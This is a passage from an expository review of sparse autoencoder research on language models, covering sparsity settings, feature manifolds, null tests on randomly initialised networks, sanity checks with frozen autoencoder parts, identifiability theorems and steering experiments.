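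In a larger test, 11 of 50 features were active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary at the same L0. Anyone choosing between them by reconstruction error would reject the true dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected error, so starting training near it doesn't help.

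An L0 of 5 produced mixed features in every latent. An L0 of 18 also produced mixed features, but many latents were still correct. An SAE learned the right features when its L0 started high and was gradually lowered to 11, but when its L0 started too low, it kept many wrong features even after L0 had risen to 11.

In a language model, a latent for French poetry might include a negative component of the "Harry Potter" feature only because the two topics rarely occur together. Someone examining that latent could conclude that the network contrasts the two topics. Strengthening the latent to steer the model would also push the activations in directions that correspond to no real text, which may be one reason steering often works poorly.

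To find a suitable L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary directions. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their directions overlap more. On the artificial data, the overlap was smallest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Text classifiers that used only a few latents also did best with SAEs at about that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

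The method takes a lot of compute because it requires training a series of SAEs at different sparsity levels. In one Gemma layer the overlap was also nearly constant over a wide range, so the method is better at ruling out low values of L0 than at identifying the right one. There may also be no single right value. In the 2024 experiments on first letters, Chanin and colleagues got the cleanest latents at an L0 of about 25 to 100, well below 200, though they warned against treating this as an optimum. In the later study, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others.

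### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

Even with the right L0, an SAE describes every concept as a set of separate directions, each present to some degree. Days of the week and temperatures don't fit this description well, because their values have an order and neighbouring values are similar. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that differed mainly in one such value. The activations formed *manifolds* (smooth curves and surfaces), with similar values close together. Moving an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" tokens to that of the "Thursday" tokens changed the model's predictions gradually, which suggests that the model uses this arrangement.

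An SAE can represent a manifold in three ways. It can *capture* the manifold with a small group of latents that together span the space containing it and are active for all of its points. It can *shatter* the manifold by assigning a different latent to each stretch. Or it can *dilute* the manifold over many overlapping latents, so that no small group is enough to represent it. In tests with 48 artificial manifolds, TopK SAEs shattered them when K was very small and diluted them when K was large. Capture worked best when K was about 4.

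Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on Llama's activations, with an L0 between 64 and 256. All five mostly diluted the manifolds. Reconstructing a manifold well took many more latents than there were dimensions in the space containing it. On the manifold of years, most SAEs had some latents that were active for years ending in a particular digit and others that indicated the decade.

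A list of these latents would suggest that the network stores separate facts about dates, with no sign that the years form a continuous sequence. The division into latents is also partly arbitrary, because many sets of overlapping patches can cover the same curve. This may be one reason SAEs with different starting weights learn different features that span the same subspace.

The proposed remedy is to interpret groups of latents. Bhalla and colleagues fitted an *Ising model*, a statistical model from physics, to the record of which latents were active together. The model estimates how strongly each pair is linked after accounting for all the other latents. Strong negative links are also useful for grouping, because latents that cover different parts of a curve are rarely active together. This method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found one that nobody had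 been looking for, which tracked the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions worked much worse.

Grouping latents adds a second stage of analysis, and it fails when a latent contributes to several manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues call it an unreliable workaround until there are methods for finding manifolds directly.

Manifolds might also prevent an SAE from finding other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to several dozen. We would expect this from Dorrell's theory, since every point on a circle lies on its own ray from the centre.

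A new latent goes wherever it lowers the average loss most. Suppose a circular feature is present on 10% of tokens, and another latent for it would lower the loss by 0.001 on each of them. The average loss then falls by 0.0001. A latent for a feature that appears once in 100,000 tokens can lower the loss by at most about 1 each time, so the average falls by at most about 0.00001. The SAE therefore reaches a lower loss by dividing the circle more finely and leaving the rare feature out. In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because the rest of the latents had accumulated on a single manifold.

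An observer might then conclude that the network lacked the missing features, or that the SAE had found nearly all the features there were. But Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When the points in their experiments also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped dividing the manifold early. This is probably because a ReLU latent has a flat boundary, which can cut a short arc off a circle but can't isolate a narrow wedge of a thick ring. The encoder may therefore limit a kind of splitting that the objective favours.

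### Treating each token as unrelated to the last

All these SAEs also ignore the order of the text. The training loss is an average over individual tokens, so shuffling the tokens would not change it. In effect, the prior treats the activities on one token as independent of those on the previous token.

*Priors in Time* finds that this assumption is badly wrong for language models.

The activations that *Priors in Time* (2025) examines correlate strongly with recent context, and their statistics change over the course of a text. They combine a slowly varying, largely predictable part with a part that reflects what is new in the current word.

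The sparsity penalty applies to every active latent on every token. A topic that lasts for 500 tokens therefore adds as much to the penalty as 500 unrelated events, even though a passage about casinos is likely to stay about casinos from one token to the next. If the SAE splits such a topic into latents that are each active only briefly, someone reading its code could conclude that the network detects the topic afresh at each word, when it may be maintaining a steady representation of the context. The dense latents that Sun and colleagues linked to the current topic suggest that some SAEs do keep part of this information, even though these latents fit the prior poorly.

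*Priors in Time* proposes Temporal Feature Analysis as a remedy. This method builds in the observed correlations over time and separates the predictable part of an activation from the rest. The predictable part revealed structure over time that ordinary SAEs missed. But researchers have to interpret each activation together with the text before it, and assume that the network itself separates predictable from new information in the same way.

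## Do sparse autoencoders find plausible features where nothing was learned?

Researchers often take a short, convincing description of a latent as a sign that the network has learned the concept described. A *null test* checks this inference by removing the supposed cause, here the network's training, and running the same method again. A researcher can replace the network's weights with random numbers, train an SAE on the resulting activations and see whether convincing descriptions still appear. Eichhorn and colleagues made a similar comparison for photographs, between ICA filters and random directions.

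The strength of the evidence depends on the probability of a good result if the network has learned the features, divided by the probability if it has not. Suppose SAEs score high on 90% of trained networks and 85% of random ones. The ratio is 1.06, so a high score should raise our confidence that a network has learned the features from 50% to only about 51%.

A null test removes only what the researcher randomises. A language model with random weights still receives real text, and the SAE attached to it is still trained. Any good features the SAE finds must come from the text, the network's architecture or the SAE itself.

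### Random versions of Pythia

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on the Pythia language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model that differ in their weights and *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens at the input.

| Version | Network weights | Embeddings |
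|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random | Learned |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random | Random, but the same each time a token occurs |
| Step 0 | Original starting weights | Original starting vectors |
| Noise control | Learned | A new random vector at every occurrence |

For the re-randomised versions, they drew new weights from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. They then trained TopK SAEs on the activations, with 32 active latents per token and 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions.

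To score the latents, they used a method called *fuzzing*. A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads examples of text that activate a latent and writes a description. It then sees more examples with some tokens marked. In some examples the marked tokens activated the latent, and in others they did not. Using only the description, the model has to tell the correctly marked examples from the rest. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

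On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The random versions scored relatively badly for the smallest model, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Reconstruction quality was also similar for the trained and random versions and often far worse for the noise control.

The noise control shows that the scores can fall when there is nothing to describe. It uses a trained network, but each token is a different vector every time it appears, so the SAE can't learn to recognise it. The random networks are untrained but receive the same vector for a token each time, which was apparently enough for a good score.

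The results held for SAEs of several sizes and for some trained on ten times as much text. Heap and colleagues also trained a very small SAE on Pythia-1B, with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time. Its reconstructions were clearly worse, but its fuzzing scores were similar to those of the large SAEs. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has captured much of a network's activity.

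### Latents that respond to one word

Heap and colleagues expected the latents of random networks to be simpler. To measure this, they took the examples that activated a latent most and calculated how widely its activation spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of the total activation that falls on token t, the *token entropy* is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

In bits, a latent that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3.

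Token entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks but tended to stay low in the random networks, so the trained and random networks differed most in the later layers. The noise control also had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. Only the trained network had latents with both high entropy and a high fuzzing score, meaning that they responded to many different tokens and still fitted a description. In the random networks, descriptions generally became less accurate as entropy rose.

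Individual latents show the difference more clearly. In layer 12 of the step 0 version of Pythia-6.9B, one latent was active on the word "trainers" regardless of its meaning, in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. In layer 20 of a fully re-randomised version, another was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its description referred to people or entities with authority over something. Someone who read only the description might conclude that a random network had a concept of authority.

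*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one of the first SAE studies, from Anthropic, had already reported this pattern. The researchers trained one SAE on a one-layer language model and another on a copy with the entries of each weight matrix shuffled. The shuffled copy yielded many latents that responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others were active in seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not interpret them sensibly. They concluded that training had created a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone could provide.

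Their human ratings also favoured the trained model, but the comparison was uneven. The rating gave points if a latent's effect on the model's output matched its description, and these points were not available to a shuffled model.

The automated scores for activity, however, had a higher median for the shuffled model. This contradicts Heap and colleagues, who cite the study as one in which automated scores separated trained from random networks. Bricken and colleagues attributed the higher median to latents that respond to a single token. The shuffled model had more of these, and they responded only to their token even when weakly active, which made them trivial to predict. Among the remaining latents, those of the trained model scored higher, while those of the shuffled model scored about as well as ordinary neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

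Other researchers made the same point when Heap and colleagues' results first appeared. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, several participants thought it went too far to compare the results with a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon appeared to show brain activity. One noted that all the sample latents from random networks in the paper's appendix responded to single tokens, which makes them the easiest kind to describe. Another was willing to bet that the features of random networks were much worse than their scores implied. These participants blamed the scoring method more than the SAEs, which is close to Heap and colleagues' own conclusion.

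Trained networks have single-token latents too. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examined 3.5 million features from five models and found that these latents were concentrated in the first layer. A high average score over all latents in a trained network can therefore be partly due to single-token latents, as it is in a random network.

### Does a random network preserve sparse structure or create it?

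Heap and colleagues consider two explanations for their results. The first is that text already has a sparse structure, which random networks preserve. Suppose that the input follows the sparse coding model, x = Wz + noise. Multiplying it by any weight matrix M gives

Mx = (MW)z + M · noise

This is the same model with the same activities z and a new dictionary MW. A linear layer can therefore pass on the sparse activities it receives even if its weights are random.

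Text is an extreme case of this model because each position holds exactly one token out of tens of thousands. If z has one entry per token, one entry is 1 and the rest are 0, and the columns of W are the embeddings. Random weights change the vectors but not z, which probably explains why random networks yield so many single-token latents. A real transformer also contains nonlinear steps and mixes information between positions, so the calculation covers only part of what happens.

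The second explanation is that random networks make their inputs look sparser. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed it through a small random network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. They did the same with Gaussian data of the same mean and standard deviation for comparison. They then trained SAEs on the data from before and after the network and measured how sparse a code could be at a given reconstruction quality.

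Before passing through the random network, the data made from sparse features allowed a much sparser code than the Gaussian data. Afterwards the difference was small, and both sets of outputs allowed a fairly sparse code. English word vectors and their Gaussian counterparts also allowed sparser codes after passing through a random network. Passing data without sparse components through a random network is therefore another way to obtain sparse activities, besides thresholding Gaussian noise in an ordinary L1 model.

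The experiments support both explanations, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in random transformers. The noise control suggests that the second explanation alone is not enough to produce latents with good descriptions. The control's activations may well have looked sparser after several layers, but they had no stable relation to the text. But the control used trained weights, so it doesn't show directly what a random network would do with noise.

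### Scores that do separate trained networks

If random networks mostly pass on what the tokens already contain, they should do badly on tests of something that no single token reveals. Board games offer such a test. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small transformers trained to predict moves, one on 16 million chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games. The networks received only lists of moves, so they could represent the positions of the pieces only by computing them from earlier moves.

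The latents can also be checked against the board. Karvonen and colleagues defined about 1,000 properties, such as "there is a knight on F3". Their *coverage* score is the average, across properties, of the best F1 score that any single latent achieves in detecting the property. For a second score, *board reconstruction*, they used 1,000 games to find latents that indicate a property with at least 95% precision, then measured how well those latents predict the positions in 1,000 other games.

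Karvonen reports in the post *Evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models* that SAEs did substantially better on both scores with the trained networks than with randomly initialised ones. Some latents matched quite specific situations. One was active only when a player could capture a pawn *en passant*, a move that is legal for a single turn.

The scoring had to exclude pieces still on their starting squares. Most pieces have not moved early in a game, so a network that encoded only the number of moves played would otherwise have appeared to represent the board. After the first layer, the trained chess network has hardly any information about the board, and an SAE there had a reconstruction score of 0.01. When Karvonen included pieces on their starting squares, the score rose to 0.52.

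Heap and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference between chess and language. Words with specific meanings tend to be rare, so a method that looks for rare activity in text also tends to find meaningful units. Useful concepts in chess need not be rare. Both this explanation and the one based on hidden information could be true, and the experiments don't separate them. The scores also depend on the researchers' list of properties, and nobody knows what score a perfect SAE would get, because the network may not represent every property separately.

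Trained language models can also differ noticeably from untrained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in the raw dimensions of three language models, without an SAE, and repeated the search on randomly initialised copies. A score of 0.5 is again chance level.

| Model | Random | Trained | Tested features that reached 0.75 in the random copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 of 175 |
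| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 of 175 |

A separate search without predefined features returned one candidate from the three random models. It grouped "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding", which have no common meaning. The paper attributes the remaining above-chance scores to similarities between embeddings that survive the random weights, as Heap and colleagues' first explanation would predict. Because the method is different, the result doesn't contradict theirs, but it shows that a search for features can fail on random networks.

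Reproducibility may be another way to distinguish trained networks from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that descriptions of SAE features from a randomly initialised GPT-2 could score highly, but the features did not recur when they trained the SAE from different initial weights. If most latents of a random network stood for common tokens, we would expect different runs to find many of the same tokens. Single-token latents may therefore not explain every high score on a random network.

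Measures of reproducibility need a null test of their own, because two large random dictionaries will contain some similar directions by chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares each score with a baseline from random dictionaries. With limited training, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5% of the random baseline.

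### Known features that SAEs miss

Nobody knows the true components of the trained networks in these comparisons, which limits their use as a test. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore began with synthetic data made from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per item. To give the SAEs the best chance, they matched these settings to the data, using 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20.

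They tested TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK keeps the largest activities across a whole batch of items, so some items can have more active latents than others. Matryoshka SAEs train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

In the more realistic of two settings, the probability that a feature was active ranged from about 0.0003% to 6.3% across features. All four types of sparse autoencoder reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

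Good reconstruction requires so few of the features because a minority of them account for nearly all the activity. These probabilities imply that the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of activity, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. An SAE can therefore miss more than half of the features and still reconstruct the data well. In a language model, the missing features would be the rare concepts, which may be what a researcher most wants to find.

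Rarity can't be the whole explanation. In the other setting, every feature was active on 0.625% of items. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, but the other three types of SAE recovered almost none while still reconstructing about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. These three types must have reconstructed most of the data with directions that were not the true features, much as Plascencia's SAEs did.

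Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents leaves training less freedom to settle on alternative directions. The features they used were independent, unlike those of real networks, but the ranking was the same on another benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

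### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Their second experiment used real language models and made part of the SAE random. This is a different null test from Heap and colleagues' because the network keeps everything it has learned. It asks how much the scores depend on what the SAE learns. There were three versions:

- With a *frozen decoder*, the dictionary directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder and biases learn.
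- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- With a *frozen encoder*, each latent responds to a random projection of the activations. The SAE learns only the threshold for activity and the dictionary.

Korznikov and colleagues trained these versions and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, using Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They measured reconstruction and how well the single best latent identified a concept, such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review. In an editing test, they inserted some of the latent values for "Tokyo" into the representation of "Paris". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris, such as the language people speak there. The table shows results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents.

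| Model and measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, variance reconstructed | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Gemma, concept from one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Gemma, editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |
| Llama, variance reconstructed | 0.805 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 0.424 |
| Llama, concept from one latent | 0.766 | 0.752 | 0.689 | 0.713 |
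| Llama, editing | 0.533 | 0.519 | 0.491 | 0.492 |

They also had GPT-4o-mini describe 200 latents from each SAE on Gemma and use the descriptions to predict which texts would activate them. For BatchTopK, the accuracy of these predictions was 0.90 with full training and 0.88 with the soft-frozen decoder, where chance is 0.5. With the frozen encoder, about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

In Korznikov and colleagues' statistical tests, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the restricted versions in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, in 21 of 30 for identifying concepts and in 20 of 30 for editing. Their claim that the restricted versions "match" fully trained SAEs is therefore too strong. Each version had only three random starts, so even the differences that were not significant could still be real. But many of the differences are small, and a score of about 0.7 for identifying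 concepts is possible without learned dictionary directions.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction can turn by 37 degrees and still have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point, and that turn can raise its cosine with a feature that was perpendicular to it from 0 to 0.6. Fully trained SAEs in Plascencia's experiment often came no closer than that to the true features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of any latent reaching a given feature exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a latent may be useful without reaching it exactly.

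They partly answer this objection with a stricter limit, a cosine of 0.95, at which a direction can reach a cosine of only about 0.31 with a perpendicular feature. Under this limit, the score for identifying concepts in Gemma fell only from 0.659 to 0.637, and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

A different weakness of the frozen decoder as a null test is that its encoder still learns. Descriptions and concept scores depend only on the latents' activity, which comes from the encoder, so an SAE with random dictionary directions can do well on them. The frozen encoder is the better test for these measures. Its lower scores suggest that learning when latents should be active helps, although the best of more than 73,000 random projections can still identify many concepts fairly well.

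The editing scores for Llama are hard to interpret because, on the layer tested, the test can hardly distinguish a working SAE from a broken one. One of the frozen JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed none of the variance and identified concepts at chance level, but its editing score was 0.485, only 0.042 below that of a fully trained JumpReLU SAE.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked the tests in a widely used benchmark collection by repeating them on the same SAE, comparing their results with known features in synthetic data, and following them through training. The tests for removing a misleading cue and for affecting only the intended class each failed more than one check. This weakens the evidence that whitening improves SAEs, which came partly from these two tests.

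The results from frozen SAEs are also relevant to learning dynamics. Korznikov and colleagues found that an ordinary JumpReLU SAE reconstructed 80% of the variance after 5% of training, compared with 86% at the end. Most dictionary directions had barely moved from their random starting values by then. Much of the early improvement therefore came from learning how to combine nearly random directions, so a falling loss at this stage is not evidence that the SAE is finding the network's features.

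### Features of the data and features of the network

A latent that responds to "papers" in a random network can have an accurate description, because the word is in the text, the activations carry information about it, and the latent detects it. But an accurate description doesn't show that the network learned a concept of papers. SAE features can describe the data correctly without being evidence of what the network learned.

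The same description could be true of a latent in a trained network that does use the word. The null tests show that a high average score gives little reason to prefer one account over the other, but not that such latents are meaningless. The case for a particular latent therefore has to rest on evidence that a random network would be unlikely to reproduce.

The problem would remain even if every score separated trained networks from random ones. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe the activations' statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. Suppose a network receives pairs of numbers (x, y) that always lie on a complicated curve, but it treats x and y as unrelated. An analysis of its activations could find the curve even though the network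 doesn't use it.

A sparse prior can also fit a network's activity better with the wrong features than with the right ones. Suppose the data contain red and blue squares and circles, and later layers of the network use colour and shape separately. A dictionary with four latents could have one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active per item. It could also have one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active per item. The second code is sparser, so an SAE would learn it even though the network never uses the combinations as units.

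To find out what a network uses, researchers need information from outside the activations they trained the SAE on. Bricken and colleagues point out that their SAE had no access to the part of the model that turns those activations into predictions. If a latent's effect on the predictions agrees with the texts that activate it, the SAE's training data alone can't explain why. The researchers had the language model Claude describe latents and then judge from the descriptions which tokens each latent would make more likely. The median accuracy was 74% for the trained model's latents, 53% for its individual neurons and 50%, or chance, for the shuffled model's latents.

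## What evidence supports reading meaning into a learned feature?

Bricken and colleagues' last test compared the texts that activate a latent with the latent's effect on the model's predictions. The two may not match, and it is unclear which of them a label such as "French text" describes. The label could express any of three claims.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The latent is active on French text and rarely on other text | Its activity on new texts, including unfamiliar kinds |
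| Component | "French" is one of the parts that make up the network's activations | Reasons to reject other dictionaries that fit the activations equally well |
| Use | Later layers use this direction when the network processes French | Changes in the output when a researcher changes the latent |

Sparse activity alone supports none of these claims, since a high enough threshold makes even Gaussian noise sparse. A readable label adds support for the description. But even a latent from a random network can pass label scoring, because the scoring doesn't compare the dictionary with a rival or use the network's later layers.

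The use claim can also be true when the component claim is false. Later layers may use the information that a text is French even if that information is spread over many directions, none of which is a separate part of the representation.

### When the data determine the dictionary

A mathematical guarantee could support the component claim. Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that sparse data can have only one possible dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its features. They assume that each item is a noiseless sum of at most k of the dictionary's m features. They also require that two different combinations of at most k features never give the same sum, which is called the *spark condition*. In the earlier example with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal, the condition holds for k = 1 but fails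 for k = 2, because the point (1, 1) then has two descriptions.

The proof is short for k = 1. Suppose the data contain one item for each of the m features, and a second dictionary of the same size also describes every item with a single feature, so that each item lies along one of its directions. Two items can't share a direction, because one would be a multiple of the other, which the spark condition rules out. The m items therefore lie along m different directions, and the two dictionaries must be the same. For larger k, the proof compares the subspaces that groups of k features span.

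The theorem guarantees that any method that reconstructs the data exactly with at most k features per item finds the same dictionary, whether it assumes a Laplace prior, a Cauchy prior or no prior. A close match between the activities and a prior would not strengthen this guarantee.

The guarantee depends on varied data. One version of the theorem assumes k + 1 random items for every combination of k features. With ten features and k = 2, there are 45 combinations, so 135 items are enough. For a dictionary the size of Li and colleagues' SAE, with about 16,000 latents and 41 active at a time, the same formula gives more than 10¹²⁰ items. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

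Hillar and Sommer also describe an experiment in which sparse coding worked without these guarantees. Researchers used a random matrix to compress 16 × 16 patches of natural images to half their size, then learned a dictionary from the compressed data. The dictionary's directions looked random, but the researchers recovered the familiar Gabor functions by correlating the activities with the original patches. A direction can therefore look meaningless even when its activity follows a clear pattern in the input.

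### Can we check the conditions on a real network?

Some of Hillar and Sommer's conditions are easy to check, and current SAEs fail at least one of them, exact reconstruction. The fully trained SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues compared on Gemma reconstructed about 85% of the variance. It is easy to limit an SAE to k active features, but we can't observe whether the network's true features meet that limit.

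The spark condition is harder to check because it concerns the true dictionary, which nobody knows. Even testing it on a learned dictionary would mean checking an enormous number of combinations of features. It is also doubtful that the data are as varied as required, since some combinations never occur in text, such as a labrador that isn't a dog.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give conditions for SAEs specifically. Their SAE has no bias or sparsity penalty and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. They prove that the true features give the lowest loss if two conditions hold:

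- The features are so rare that an item almost never contains more than one.
- No two feature directions have a positive dot product, so they are perpendicular or point away from each other.

If the SAE also has exactly as many latents as there are features, this solution is unique.

Both conditions are very restrictive. Dorrell notes that a space with d dimensions can hold at most 2d directions whose pairwise dot products are all zero or negative. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so it could have no more than 1,536 such features, while the SAE that Dorrell tested has 24,576 latents. Typical SAEs also have dozens of latents active on each token, not one. So either the latents resemble the network's features and the theorem's conditions fail, or they don't and the SAE has not found the features.

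When several features are active, an SAE with exactly the right directions can still report the wrong activities, as an example from Cui and colleagues shows. Three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their activities on one item are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third mostly cancel, which leaves the activation (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns activities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It reconstructs the activation perfectly, but it misses the third feature and ranks the weakest feature as the strongest.

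A better encoder couldn't solve this problem, because adding the same amount to the activities of both opposite features doesn't change the activation. A later layer that receives only this activation can't recover the original activities either. The components we would call the true ones in the data may therefore differ from the quantities the network can use.

Researchers can try to compensate for missing guarantees with information from outside the activations. Tang and colleagues propose *feature anchoring*, which ties some learned features to directions the researcher already knows. Anchoring improved feature recovery on their synthetic data, but it helps less with discovering features, because someone has to find the anchors first.

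The theorems show that finding true components from sparse data is possible in principle. They don't show that an SAE has found them in a language model, where the checks we can make suggest that the theorems' assumptions don't hold. The features could still be right, because the assumptions are sufficient conditions and an SAE might succeed without them.

### What happens when researchers change a latent

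Testing whether a network uses a latent requires an experiment on the network. In one common method, *steering*, a researcher increases the latent's activity while the model generates text and checks whether the text changes as expected from the latent's label.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested whether the latents that detect a concept are also the ones that produce it. They sampled 100 latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each latent, they used a method called the *logit lens* to list the 20 tokens that its dictionary direction would promote most if the model turned it straight into a prediction. They then calculated two scores:

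- The *input score* is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear in the list.
- The *output score* measures how much more likely a token from the list becomes when the researchers strengthen the latent after the neutral words "In my experience,".

Few latents had both high input scores and high output scores. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. In the layers between, both scores tended to be low.

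One latent in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and was active on words such as "primary". Strengthening it moderately had no clear effect, but strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0, but strengthening it made the model write fluently about a girl's hair. Selecting latents by the words that activate them would have found the first and missed the second.

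Removing latents with low output scores roughly doubled how often the steered text contained words from the latent's list, while removing latents at random did not help. This test is partly circular, because the output score measures whether strengthening the latent promotes words from the same list. AxBench is a more independent benchmark. It rates whether steered text contains a concept, reads well and follows the instructions. The table shows its scores for Gemma-2-9B, where higher is better.

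| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, originally published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that their selected latents improved scores two- to threefold over the originally published result, but the gains over their own repetition of that result were 86% and 21%. The average for the selected latents also appears to leave out concepts whose latents had low output scores, and these concepts may have been harder. Even so, the results show that some latents affect the output as their directions suggest, and that a latent's activity poorly predicts which ones do.

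Later work on steering supports this. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds across several tasks and methods that choosing latents only by how strongly their activity correlates with a behaviour is not the best strategy.

A latent that doesn't respond to steering may still matter. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first discarded latents with almost no effect on the output, then measured how strongly the rest had to be steered. In a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of the remaining latents in layer 20 did not respond within the tested range, compared with 46% in layer 36. A researcher who tried only this range might conclude that nearly half of the remaining latents in layer 36 do nothing. The increase is surprising because Arad and colleagues found high output scores in late layers, but the two studies measured different things.

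Researchers can also remove a latent and measure how the network's output changes. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, studied CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. For each image, they estimated how much the score would fall if a latent's activity were set to zero. Unlike steering, this tests a latent at its actual strength. They found hundreds of latents that influenced the score for unexpected reasons, such as words with several meanings or writing in the image. They also found that a skin lesion classifier built on CLIP relied on the background of the photographs. Correcting this made the classifier more robust, which is good evidence that it had been using the background.

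Researchers can test description and control together when they understand a task well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had established which parts of the network do this and that they need the two names and their order. Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary for this information from labelled sentences and used it as a standard for judging SAEs.

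"Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control" tested whether a model still worked with reconstructed activations, whether swapping a few features could change a name or the order of the names, and whether individual features matched this information. The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) contained interpretable features, but these controlled the model less well than features from a dictionary built with labels. SAEs also tended to learn only the stronger of two properties, even when the network needed both. The absence of a latent for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use that concept.

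### Why an effect does not identify the network's own unit

If strengthening a latent has exactly the effect its label predicts, this shows that the latent's direction affects the output. The network may still divide its activations differently from the dictionary.

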